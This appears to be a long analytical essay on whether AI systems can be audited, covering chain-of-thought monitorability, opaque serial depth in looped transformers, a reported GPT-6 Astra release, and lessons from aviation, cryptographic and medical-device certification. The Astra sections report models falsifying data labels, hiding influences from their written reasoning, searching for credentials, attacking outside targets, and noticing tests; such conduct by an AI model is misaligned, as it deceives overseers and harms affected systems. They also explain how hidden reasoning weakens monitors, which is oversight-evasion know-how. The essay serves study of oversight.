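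In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, monitorability rose early on and then changed little. This somewhat eased a common worry that such training makes models harder to monitor, though the researchers warned that much larger runs might be different.

### How much a model can compute between words

Large models may be harder to monitor because they do more computation for each token, which leaves more room for reasoning that isn't written out. Korbak and colleagues argued that a transformer can do only a limited amount of reasoning this way, so long reasoning has to pass through text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) expresses that limit as a number.

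Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read. Only steps that must happen one after another count. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the first four additions can happen at once, then the next two, then the last. Adding n numbers therefore contributes about log₂ n to the depth, however many processors share the work.

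A toy network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

- In the first layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result. That makes two steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds them up (two steps) and applies the function (one step), for a total of four.
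- The output multiplies and adds, which takes three steps.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For a language model, the count restarts each time the model writes a token, because a person can read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated upper bounds on the depth for the Gemma 3 family of open-weight models in terms of T, the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Bound on opaque serial depth | At the model's maximum length |
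|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Depth grows slowly as a model gets bigger. The largest of these models has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's depth. If that model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it can carry out more than a hundred million steps in sequence, with at most 11,662 between readable points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems like this, which can reason at length overall but only briefly without producing something a person can read.

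The figures are upper bounds, since the same calculation might be arranged in a shallower way, and finding the shallowest arrangement is generally intractable. They also depend on a judgment about what counts as readable. A token is an ordinary piece of text, but it may reveal very little about the computation that produced it. Depth limits how much a model could reason in private, but a shallow model can still write uninformative reasoning.

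### Loops that produce no text

Some designs remove the limit. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes once through the stack of layers. A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, perhaps several times, before it writes anything. Engineers call this recurrent depth. Each pass can continue the reasoning of the previous one, and the intermediate results are lists of numbers that people cannot read directly.

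Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a rule of thumb for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ w + log₂ T + 17),

where w is the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside it. (The logarithms are rounded up.) For a hypothetical model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and texts of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Looping then multiplies the depth.

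| Design | Depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, one pass | 5,160 |
| 60 layers, of which 20 run four times | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, all run eight times | 41,280 |
| 1,000 steps of reasoning in hidden numbers instead of text | 5,160,000 |

By Redwood's count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The second design in the table is below that figure and is no deeper than an ordinary model with 120 layers. The third is well above it. The last corresponds to an experimental method in which the model feeds its internal state straight back to its first layer and writes no reasoning. How far a looped model has moved away from written reasoning depends on the number of loops and how much of the model they cover, so an auditor learns little from the word "looped" alone.

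Companies have a strong reason to try looped models, which reuse the same parameters and so can do more at a given size. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If those savings held for frontier models, a company that avoided loops would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance. That would be a much larger monitorability tax than the one in the hypothetical example above.

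### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its forthcoming model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

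Two days after the report, OpenAI released the model, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The researchers ran an updated version of the 2025 evaluations on Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without encouraging either model to hide anything.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
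|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty or nearly so, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In a few tests, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. In one set of health questions, for instance, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

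Part of the improvement in monitoring actions was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one exercise, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid the leak less skilfully.

Astra can also do more without any written reasoning. According to OpenAI, work by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a mode with reasoning switched off, but the ability still matters because a model that can do a harmful task without written reasoning can leave that task out of the reasoning it does write.

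### Better behaviour and weaker monitoring

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it behaved better than Sol in the company's tests. In the largest test, researchers took 54,218 tasks from employees' past work with OpenAI's coding agent and had each model produce the next turn, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for serious misbehaviour, meaning something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Milder flags were also less common for Astra (13.6% of tasks, compared with 19.5% for Sol), although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often.

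The number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model. If Astra reveals less, the monitor may be missing more of its misbehaviour. If every serious flag was correct and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, then Sol misbehaved seriously about 81 times, and the monitor missed about 8 of those cases. Astra's actual total likewise depends on how much of its misbehaviour the monitor caught.

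| Share of Astra's misbehaviour caught | True number of cases | Undetected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 | 4 |
| 80% | 43 | 9 |
| 60% | 57 | 23 |
| 40% | 85 | 51 |

On these assumptions, Astra behaved better than Sol if the monitor caught more than 42% of Astra's misbehaviour, but it left fewer undetected cases only if the monitor caught more than 81%. Between those figures, Astra would behave better but leave more misbehaviour undetected. The catch rate is probably high for conspicuous acts like deleting data, since OpenAI found that a monitor can usually recognise them from the actions alone. The concern is greater for subtle failures. When a model does poor work on purpose, its actions can look the same as an honest mistake, and its reasoning may be the only evidence that the poor work was deliberate.

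Outside testers were more cautious. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and 51% at the highest, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. In the AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

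Apollo's work also shows that readable reasoning helps auditors only if they are allowed to see it. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. It could not read Sol's at all, so it had to use an older model to compare how often models mentioned being tested.

### Whether the loops are to blame

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) accepts that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing" and gives three reasons, none of which involves architecture. First, OpenAI has tried since its first reasoning model to leave the reasoning unsupervised, because training a model on how its reasoning looks can make that text less informative. This has become harder because models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges. Second,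 models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better training before the reasoning stage has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain why Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains. Such control is only one part of monitorability, and the statement doesn't directly address Astra's shorter reasoning or the larger set of tasks it can do without a written chain of thought.

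Critics doubt the broader claim. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, an online post, describes a test in which models had to track variables through a series of simple additions and give the final value without writing out any reasoning. At a 50% success rate, Astra could follow a series about four times as long as Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. According to the post, this proves nothing by itself but is surprising for a model of supposedly limited depth. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, instead questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning.

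Pachocki's third reason and the critics' explanation predict the same result. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning may have learned more in training, or it may have more steps available between tokens, and an arithmetic test can't distinguish the two. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in their loops and compare how monitorable they are. Outsiders can't do this with Astra because they don't have its design or training data.

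Many of the critics were less worried about Astra than about what might follow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that, if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed out to Kahn that reading chains of thought had been one of the only ways to work out what happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

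OpenAI shares some of this concern. It expects that further declines like Astra's would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond some limit, which it hasn't specified, unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well outside training. It is also working on alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity.

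### What companies could disclose

The argument over Astra was hard to settle partly because the relevant facts were secret. A week after the release, Redwood Research asked AI companies for three things in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026).

The first is a regular, externally verified report on how much hidden reasoning a company's designs allow. Redwood suggests opaque serial depth as the measure because a company can publish it without revealing much else. The report would give the rough range of depths across all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It would include internal prototypes, since a company may settle on a design long before it releases anything. Verifiers could interview employees instead of inspecting the designs, provided that staff also had a way to report false statements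 to the verifiers. A company could also report how much a new method improves a model's performance overall and how much it improves performance without written reasoning. A much larger gain without written reasoning would be a warning sign.

Redwood's second request is that companies publish their views and test results on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the unredacted data. The experts would judge whether each company had described its evidence accurately. They would also run their own experiments and publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets where appropriate.

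The third is a written policy. In it, a company would explain which designs it thinks could greatly increase hidden reasoning, what evidence would persuade it that such a design was still safe to monitor, and how it intends to weigh performance against monitorability. Companies would also indicate how much they are investing in such designs.

Redwood admits that this would require companies to share some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest justifies it. The proposal would burden companies far less than a ban on loops, because a company could keep any design whose effects it was willing to measure and report. But it relies on companies to cooperate, and a company that had moved furthest from written reasoning would have the most to lose by doing so.

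Depth's one large advantage over the other measures is that engineers can calculate it from a design before they train anything, when the design is still easy to change. But Redwood Research deliberately counts ordinary text as readable even if training has garbled it, so a company could keep its depth constant while its models' reasoning became shorter, vaguer or less honest. Astra's reasoning did become shorter, and a depth figure alone would not have revealed that. Depth also doesn't capture a switch from agents that exchange text to agents that exchange hidden numbers, if the agents are already deeply recurrent. A company under pressure to report a low depth might therefore seek gains through changes that depth doesn't capture, which is the kind of displacement that critics of auditing predict. The tests of monitorability in Redwood's second request would catch at least some of these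 changes, but they are slower and more expensive, and they depend on outsiders being able to read the reasoning.

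## What certified software shows

Aviation authorities have required auditable software for decades, and regulators of medical devices and government cryptography have their own rules. The results have been mixed. Airliners whose software went through these audits have an excellent safety record, though nobody has separated the audits' effect from other causes. Engineers have also made mid-air collisions less likely in simulations by replacing hand-written rules with computer-calculated tables. In other cases, certification has discouraged repairs or produced paperwork that hid a danger.

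### From requirement to test

Developers of airliner software usually seek approval by following DO-178C, a standard from the non-profit organisation RTCA. It replaced DO-178B, published in 1992, and keeps most of that standard's structure. *Safety certification of airborne software* (Dodd and Habli, 2012) explains that authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mandate standards like these to make software engineering auditable.

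The developer first assigns each piece of software a level, based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Software at a higher level must meet more objectives and pass a stricter test of its code. The table gives the number of objectives in DO-178B, as listed in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011).

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
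|---|---|---|---|
| A | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | 66 | Every condition, shown to matter independently |
| B | A large loss of safety margin, or an overloaded crew | 65 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major | 57 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 28 | No rule for code |
| E | None | None | No rule for code |

Developers also have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An auditor can follow these links in both directions to find requirements that have no test, and code that has no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. Tests based on the requirements can easily miss such code, so developers also have to measure how much of the code their tests have run, as the last column of the table shows.

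The rule for Level A is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose an aircraft may reverse its engines' thrust only if "(A and B) or C" is true. A means that the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight, B that the throttle is at idle, and C that a mechanic has switched on a ground-test mode. The tests must show that each of the three can change the outcome while the other two stay the same. Four tests are enough:

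| Test | A | B | C | Reverse thrust allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Only A differs between tests 1 and 2, only B between tests 1 and 3, and only C between tests 3 and 4. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", tests 2 and 3 would return "yes" instead of "no" and expose the mistake. The weaker rule for Level B might not catch it, because that rule requires only one "yes" and one "no". A developer could get both by running one test with A and B true and another with everything false, and each test would give the same result with either word.

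In general, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues found in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001) that some real aircraft code had decisions with 36 or more conditions. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while running all 69 billion combinations at 100 a second would take almost 22 years.

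### What the rule finds and what it costs

Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* describes a survey in which many developers called MC/DC difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant. Companies rarely publish their test results, so outsiders have had little evidence to judge these complaints by.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested about 6,000 lines of software that kept a scientific satellite pointing in the right direction. After testing every function, they measured coverage and wrote extra tests to satisfy MC/DC. The extra work took about 40% of all testing time and found important errors that the functional tests could not have detected. Most of the code that the functional tests had missed was for handling faults, such as a broken magnetic sensor, because no sensor had failed in the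 simulations. The analysis also found a function for applying a safety limit that the program never called. Another function already did the same job, so the developers could delete the unused one.

This is a single project, and it isn't an aircraft, but it shows how making a system checkable can lead people to faults they would otherwise have left in place. Rushby adds that MC/DC has an indirect benefit. Developers have to write very detailed requirements, because the tests must come from the requirements and still reach every branch of the code. A company that replaced MC/DC with another thorough testing method could lose that benefit without noticing.

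Estimates of the total cost vary widely. Hilderman (2014), a consultant, writes in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* that DO-178B raised costs by 20–40%. Industry figures suggest a much larger burden at the top level, with developers writing 3–12 lines of code a day at Level A compared with 25–64 at Level D. Some of that difference is probably because software that controls an aircraft's flight is harder to write than software whose failure would be a minor nuisance. Dodd and Habli also note that the audits take a long time and that developers cannot predict the outcome.

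### A good record with several explanations

Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reports that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner carrying passengers to a software failure. According to Rushby, warning systems that depend on software have also largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots fly sound aircraft into the ground, which once accounted for half of all aviation deaths.

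Both of them wrote before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, but even the earlier safety record could not show that the standard worked, because airliner manufacturers everywhere followed much the same standard and there was no comparison group. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, point out that careful developers might both comply with the standard and build safe software, in which case compliance would accompany safety without causing it. Rushby lists other possible explanations for the record, including experienced companies, slow changes in aircraft design, close supervision of suppliers and thorough investigation of every accident.

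The standard's levels could have provided a comparison, since Level A demands more than Level B. The only published test Daniels cites, an analysis of software for a military transport aircraft, found no significant difference in anomaly rates between the two levels. But DO-178B had only one more objective for Level A than for Level B, so a small study might easily miss the benefit. Daniels proposes checking an existing open-source program to each level in turn and counting the faults found for the effort spent.

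The target for the most serious failures is too strict for accident statistics to confirm. Rushby gives one derivation of it. Suppose that 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10⁷ hours in all, and that each aircraft has 100 ways to fail catastrophically. If none of these is to happen in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of about

1/(10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

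To be 95% confident of a rate that low, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. Even if all 22,000 jets ran the same software for 3,000 hours a year, that would take 45 years.

DO-178C doesn't measure failure rates anyway, because its objectives concern whether the software meets its requirements. Rushby connects the two by supposing that more checking makes it likelier that the software has no dangerous fault at all:

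chance of failure ≤ chance that a dangerous fault exists × chance that it causes a failure if it does.

Rushby guesses from known incidents that recent aircraft software fails about once every 10⁷ hours, or more often. Ordinary testing of the complete aircraft might already ensure that a faulty program fails less than one time in a thousand. To reach the estimated rate, the standard would then only have to reduce the chance of a dangerous fault to one in 10,000. These figures are rough, but they show how the standard could get credit for safety that came from test flights.

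Other industries have less reason for confidence in software certification. In *Software for Dependable Systems*, the National Academies (2007) judged that certification schemes had a mixed record and that some were largely ineffective.

### Collision avoidance without readable rules

In 1978 an airliner and a small Cessna collided over San Diego, killing 144 people. The accident spurred the FAA to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS (Kochenderfer and Holland, 2012). The current version, TCAS II, tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. They had to make it alert pilots early enough to prevent a collision, but without so many false alarms that pilots might start to ignore every alert (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007).

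An engineer can read any one of these rules, but the rules interact, and *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the logic is difficult to modify. The FAA therefore sponsored a family of successors called ACAS X. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes the approach. Engineers specify what they want to avoid, and a computer finds the best advice, so engineers don't write the rules themselves.

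1. They describe each moment of an encounter as a state, which includes the aircraft's relative height, their climb rates, the time left before they come close and the advice the pilot already has.
2. They estimate the probability of moving from each state to every other one in the next second, given each possible piece of advice.
3. They assign costs, with a very high one for a collision and much lower ones for alerting the pilot or reversing earlier advice.
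4. The computer works backwards from the end of the encounter and stores the expected cost of each piece of advice in every state.

In symbols, with J(s) for the lowest expected cost from state s onwards, c for the immediate cost, and P for the probability of reaching the next state s′ after advice a,

J(s) = lowest value over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)].

During a flight, the system weighs the aircraft's possible states and gives the advice with the lowest average penalty. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries 50. If the chance of a collision is 1% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the average penalty is 100 for staying silent and 10 + 50 = 60 for alerting, so the system alerts the pilot. If the chance without an alert were 0.4%, the average penalty for staying silent would be 40, and the system would wait.

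In studies comparing it with TCAS II, ACAS X reduced the risk of a mid-air collision by 59% and unnecessary disruptive alerts by 25%. Engineers can usually reduce one of these by accepting more of the other, so reducing both is a real gain. The result fits the view that requiring a system's workings to be readable can make it less capable and less safe. But the change of method may not account for all of the improvement, because the designers of ACAS X also had decades of experience with TCAS.

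Nobody can follow the finished tables entry by entry, but auditors can still inspect much else about the system. They can read the list of costs and ask why an alert costs 50 and not 500, although that list isn't a plain statement of anyone's priorities. Holland and colleagues first optimised for safety and fewer alerts, then tuned the system to make its behaviour acceptable in operation. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, also gives pilots vertical alerts equivalent to those of TCAS II, to limit retraining and confusion, according to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022). So the designers kept the advice familiar to pilots, who must act on it in seconds, and gave up readability only in the underlying calculations.

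Certification rests mostly on test results. Aerospace America reports that ACAS Xa was tested on millions of simulated encounters and 180,000 real ones recorded by radar near busy airports, and that industry groups analysed the outcomes before flight tests. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues proved which advice is safe under precise assumptions about how the aircraft move. They compared the tables in a development version of ACAS X with their theorem and found cases where the advice conflicted with it. The ACAS Xa standard, which RTCA published in 2018, supplies the tables, so manufacturers don't have to calculate their own. DO-178C lets a developer verify such data separately from the program that reads it.

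This worked partly because a simulator can determine whether two aircraft would have collided. A system that drafts medical advice would be harder to certify this way, because no simulator can determine with certainty whether the advice was good. Even for aircraft, if the engineers optimise the tables on the assumption that pilots respond within five seconds and then run the simulations on the same assumption, the tests will not reveal what happens when a pilot takes ten seconds.

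### When a repair has no certificate

US government agencies must protect sensitive data with cryptographic software or hardware that has been validated under the FIPS 140 standard. An accredited laboratory tests each product, known as a module, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the results. Each certificate names the exact version tested.

This precision causes trouble when someone discovers a security hole. The repaired version is unvalidated, even though the flawed one keeps its validation, as NIST explains in *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated 4 December 2026). NIST also regards unvalidated cryptography as giving government data no protection, so an official who reads the rules literally might conclude that only the version with the known hole is acceptable.

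NIST doesn't want officials to reach that conclusion. It strongly recommends installing the repair, then having a laboratory test the new version and submitting it for faster review. But it leaves the decision to each agency, because it has neither the information nor the authority to make it. If attackers had a 0.1% chance of exploiting the hole each day, an agency that waited 60 days for a new certificate would have about a 6% chance of being attacked through it (1 − 0.999⁶⁰). The agency would have to weigh that risk against the chance that a hurried repair introduces a new fault.

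The wait depends partly on how many other products are in the queue. In early July 2026, sec-certs (2026), a project that tracks security certificates, listed 293 modules in the validation process. Certificates can also become outdated even when the software hasn't changed. NIST scheduled all validations under the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, and no longer accepts them for new systems.

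Validation gives agencies an incentive to leave a security hole open to keep a certificate, though it is unknown how many have done so. This incentive comes more from tying validation to one exact version than from making the module auditable. A company that serves a language model faces a similar choice, since an auditor's approval of last month's exact parameters does not cover this month's.

### Safety equipment that was too expensive to approve

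Certification can also keep useful equipment out of aircraft. A small plane can stall at any speed if its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Military jets and large airliners often carry an indicator that shows this angle. Such indicators were rare on small planes, although loss of control was a cause of 40% of fatal accidents between 2001 and 2010, according to an analysis that AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, helped lead. A certified indicator cost $5,000 or more and could take a long time to reach the cockpit, according to Aviation Today's *FAA Alters Angle of Attack for Crash Prevention* (2014).

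In 2014 the FAA made angle of attack indicators easier to approve, saying that the effort and cost of approval had limited their use (*FAA Clears Path for Installation of Angle of Attack Indicators*, State Aviation Journal). Two years later it did the same for many kinds of optional equipment, including terrain warnings and smoke detectors, in *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016). The FAA (2019) presents this as part of a wider move from prescribing methods to judging results.

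Weaker checks might save lives if they make a safety device cheaper and more owners buy it. Suppose a fully certified indicator prevents 50% of stall accidents in the planes that carry it, and a less thoroughly checked one prevents 40%. If 10% of owners would buy the certified indicator and 40% would buy the cheaper one, the certified indicator would prevent 5% of stall accidents across the fleet and the cheaper one would prevent 16%. An auditor who examined only the devices would conclude that the certified one was safer.

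The policy limits the harm a failure can cause. It excludes airliners, and the simplified route is only for equipment whose failure would have a minor effect. Applicants must assume that the device will fail and show that the pilot could still cope. Pilots may not use it as a substitute for a required instrument, and manufacturers must report defects. In return, the FAA can accept a manufacturer's own statement that it complies with an industry standard, and it doesn't normally inspect the factory.

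*Seeing NORSEE Benefits* (Croft, 2019), by an FAA writer, reviews the policy's first three years. A maker of sun visors got its first approval in six weeks instead of the usual 18 to 24 months. The maker of a small flight display expected to spend about 90% less bringing it to market, but couldn't say whether the process was faster. Both companies benefit from the policy, so they aren't neutral judges of it. The FAA had issued only about a dozen approvals by then, including some for USB chargers and tablet mounts, which seem unlikely to prevent many accidents.

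It is much less certain whether the policy has made flying safer. *A Long Term Plan of “Attack”* (2016), in the FAA's safety magazine, still treated the effect of the newly approved indicators on loss of control as an open question. The policy recommends a database of equipment in use and feedback from pilots, but only "when practical". So the policy is supported by plausible reasoning and lower costs, but not by a measured fall in accidents.

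### A safety case that missed the fire

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot duct. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that it was safe enough to fly. Rushby reports that the inquiry judged the document worthless.

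The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009). BAE Systems had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified" while giving the ministry the impression that the work was finished. The ministry's team and QinetiQ did not examine the safety case properly. Most of the people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe, so they saw their task as documenting its safety rather than looking for danger.

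This resembles what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, in which the records satisfy outsiders while the work goes on as before. It is weaker evidence that the audit moved risk elsewhere, because the dangerous duct and refuelling equipment long predated the safety case and were within its scope. But the finished document could still do harm by giving officials a reason to stop looking.

Haddon-Cave's conclusion also supports auditing, because he thought a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He recommended making these documents shorter, easier to understand, and more focused on the main hazards. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that writers would start by looking for what could go wrong. A longer document would have made the Nimrod more traceable on paper, but it would not have made anyone more likely to notice the duct.

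### Software that met its requirements

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, and had designed the system to act on a single sensor. MCAS behaved as Boeing had specified, so testing the code against its requirements would not have revealed the danger.

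Rushby had warned of this kind of failure years earlier. Essentially all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements, and none from programming errors. DO-178C takes safety requirements from a separate analysis of the whole aircraft and checks that the software meets them. It may therefore be very effective within its scope and still not address the larger danger of bad requirements. This gap in coverage doesn't by itself show that certification moved any risk elsewhere.

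Stronger evidence comes from the investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose majority staff published the final report in September 2020. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, and they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. The FAA later agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

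These choices kept an important part of the aircraft away from the people best placed to question it. That fits the prediction that companies will adapt to what auditors examine, although Boeing was also competing with Airbus and had commercial reasons to avoid retraining pilots whatever the certification rules. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an unexpected activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic, which should have prompted closer attention.

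The case also weakens an argument for letting companies check themselves, because insiders' knowledge helps oversight only if they are free to pass it on. The FAA authorises some manufacturers' employees to do much of its oversight. Rushby acknowledged the apparent conflict of interest, but thought insiders might know a system better than any visiting inspector. According to the committee's report, some of these employees at Boeing knew about the problems with MCAS, but the information did not reach the FAA.

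Boeing and the FAA both said the MAX had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as proof that the regulations were inadequate. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and strengthens the FAA's supervision of the employees it authorises. The law widened the scope of the audit but did not require more readable code.

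### Approving changes in advance

AI makes the problem with FIPS 140 more pressing, because developers may want to retrain a model every few months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a new application before a manufacturer significantly changes an approved medical device. In December 2022 Congress explicitly authorized it to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make specified changes without applying again.

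The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that detects cancer on scans. The manufacturer's plan might allow it to retrain the model on scans from new machines, provided that the new version finds at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The new version could go into use as soon as it met both conditions. If the plan covered only adults, the manufacturer would have to apply again before the system could be used on children.

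The FDA thus approves a procedure and a range of future versions, while a FIPS certificate covers one version. This lets patients benefit from improvements sooner, but it relies on the procedure to catch worse versions. Suppose the test wrongly passes a worse model 5% of the time. A manufacturer that tried 20 worse models would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reusing the same test scans makes this more likely, because engineers learn which changes raise the score. A plan needs fresh test data and monitoring after each release, and an auditor needs records of both failed and passing versions.

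Aviation has been more cautious. A neural network's code is mostly multiplications and additions with few decisions, so a handful of tests can satisfy MC/DC completely. DO-178C's tests of code reveal little about the network, because the behaviour that matters depends on its learned parameters, and engineers cannot trace individual parameters to requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed replacing some of that traceability with "learning assurance". In its March 2024 concept paper, the agency asks developers to justify their choice of training data, control the training process and show that the finished model performs well across the conditions in which people will use it. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and the agency left more autonomous ones for later. In November 2025 the agency published its first formal proposal for detailed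 guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation.

The FAA published a roadmap in July 2024 that distinguishes a model whose training ends before it enters service from one that keeps learning in flight. The agency plans to start with applications where a failure would do little harm and gain experience there before moving to critical ones. A model that has stopped learning can at least be the same in flight as it was during the audit. If the model keeps learning, an auditor would have to approve limits on how it could change and a procedure for checking that it stayed within them.

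## What auditors catch and what they miss in AI systems

Approving a system, or a procedure for changing it, protects people only if someone notices its mistakes, and making the system readable doesn't guarantee that anyone will. In a series of experiments, people who could see how a model worked were often worse at correcting its largest mistakes than people who saw only its predictions. Auditors have more time and better tools, but they have still missed planted flaws when they could only query a model. Access to the model's parameters and training data gives them more information, and a company can provide that access without building a simpler model.

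### Readable models and overlooked mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices. The model's presentation differed only in whether it used two features or eight and whether participants also saw its weights.

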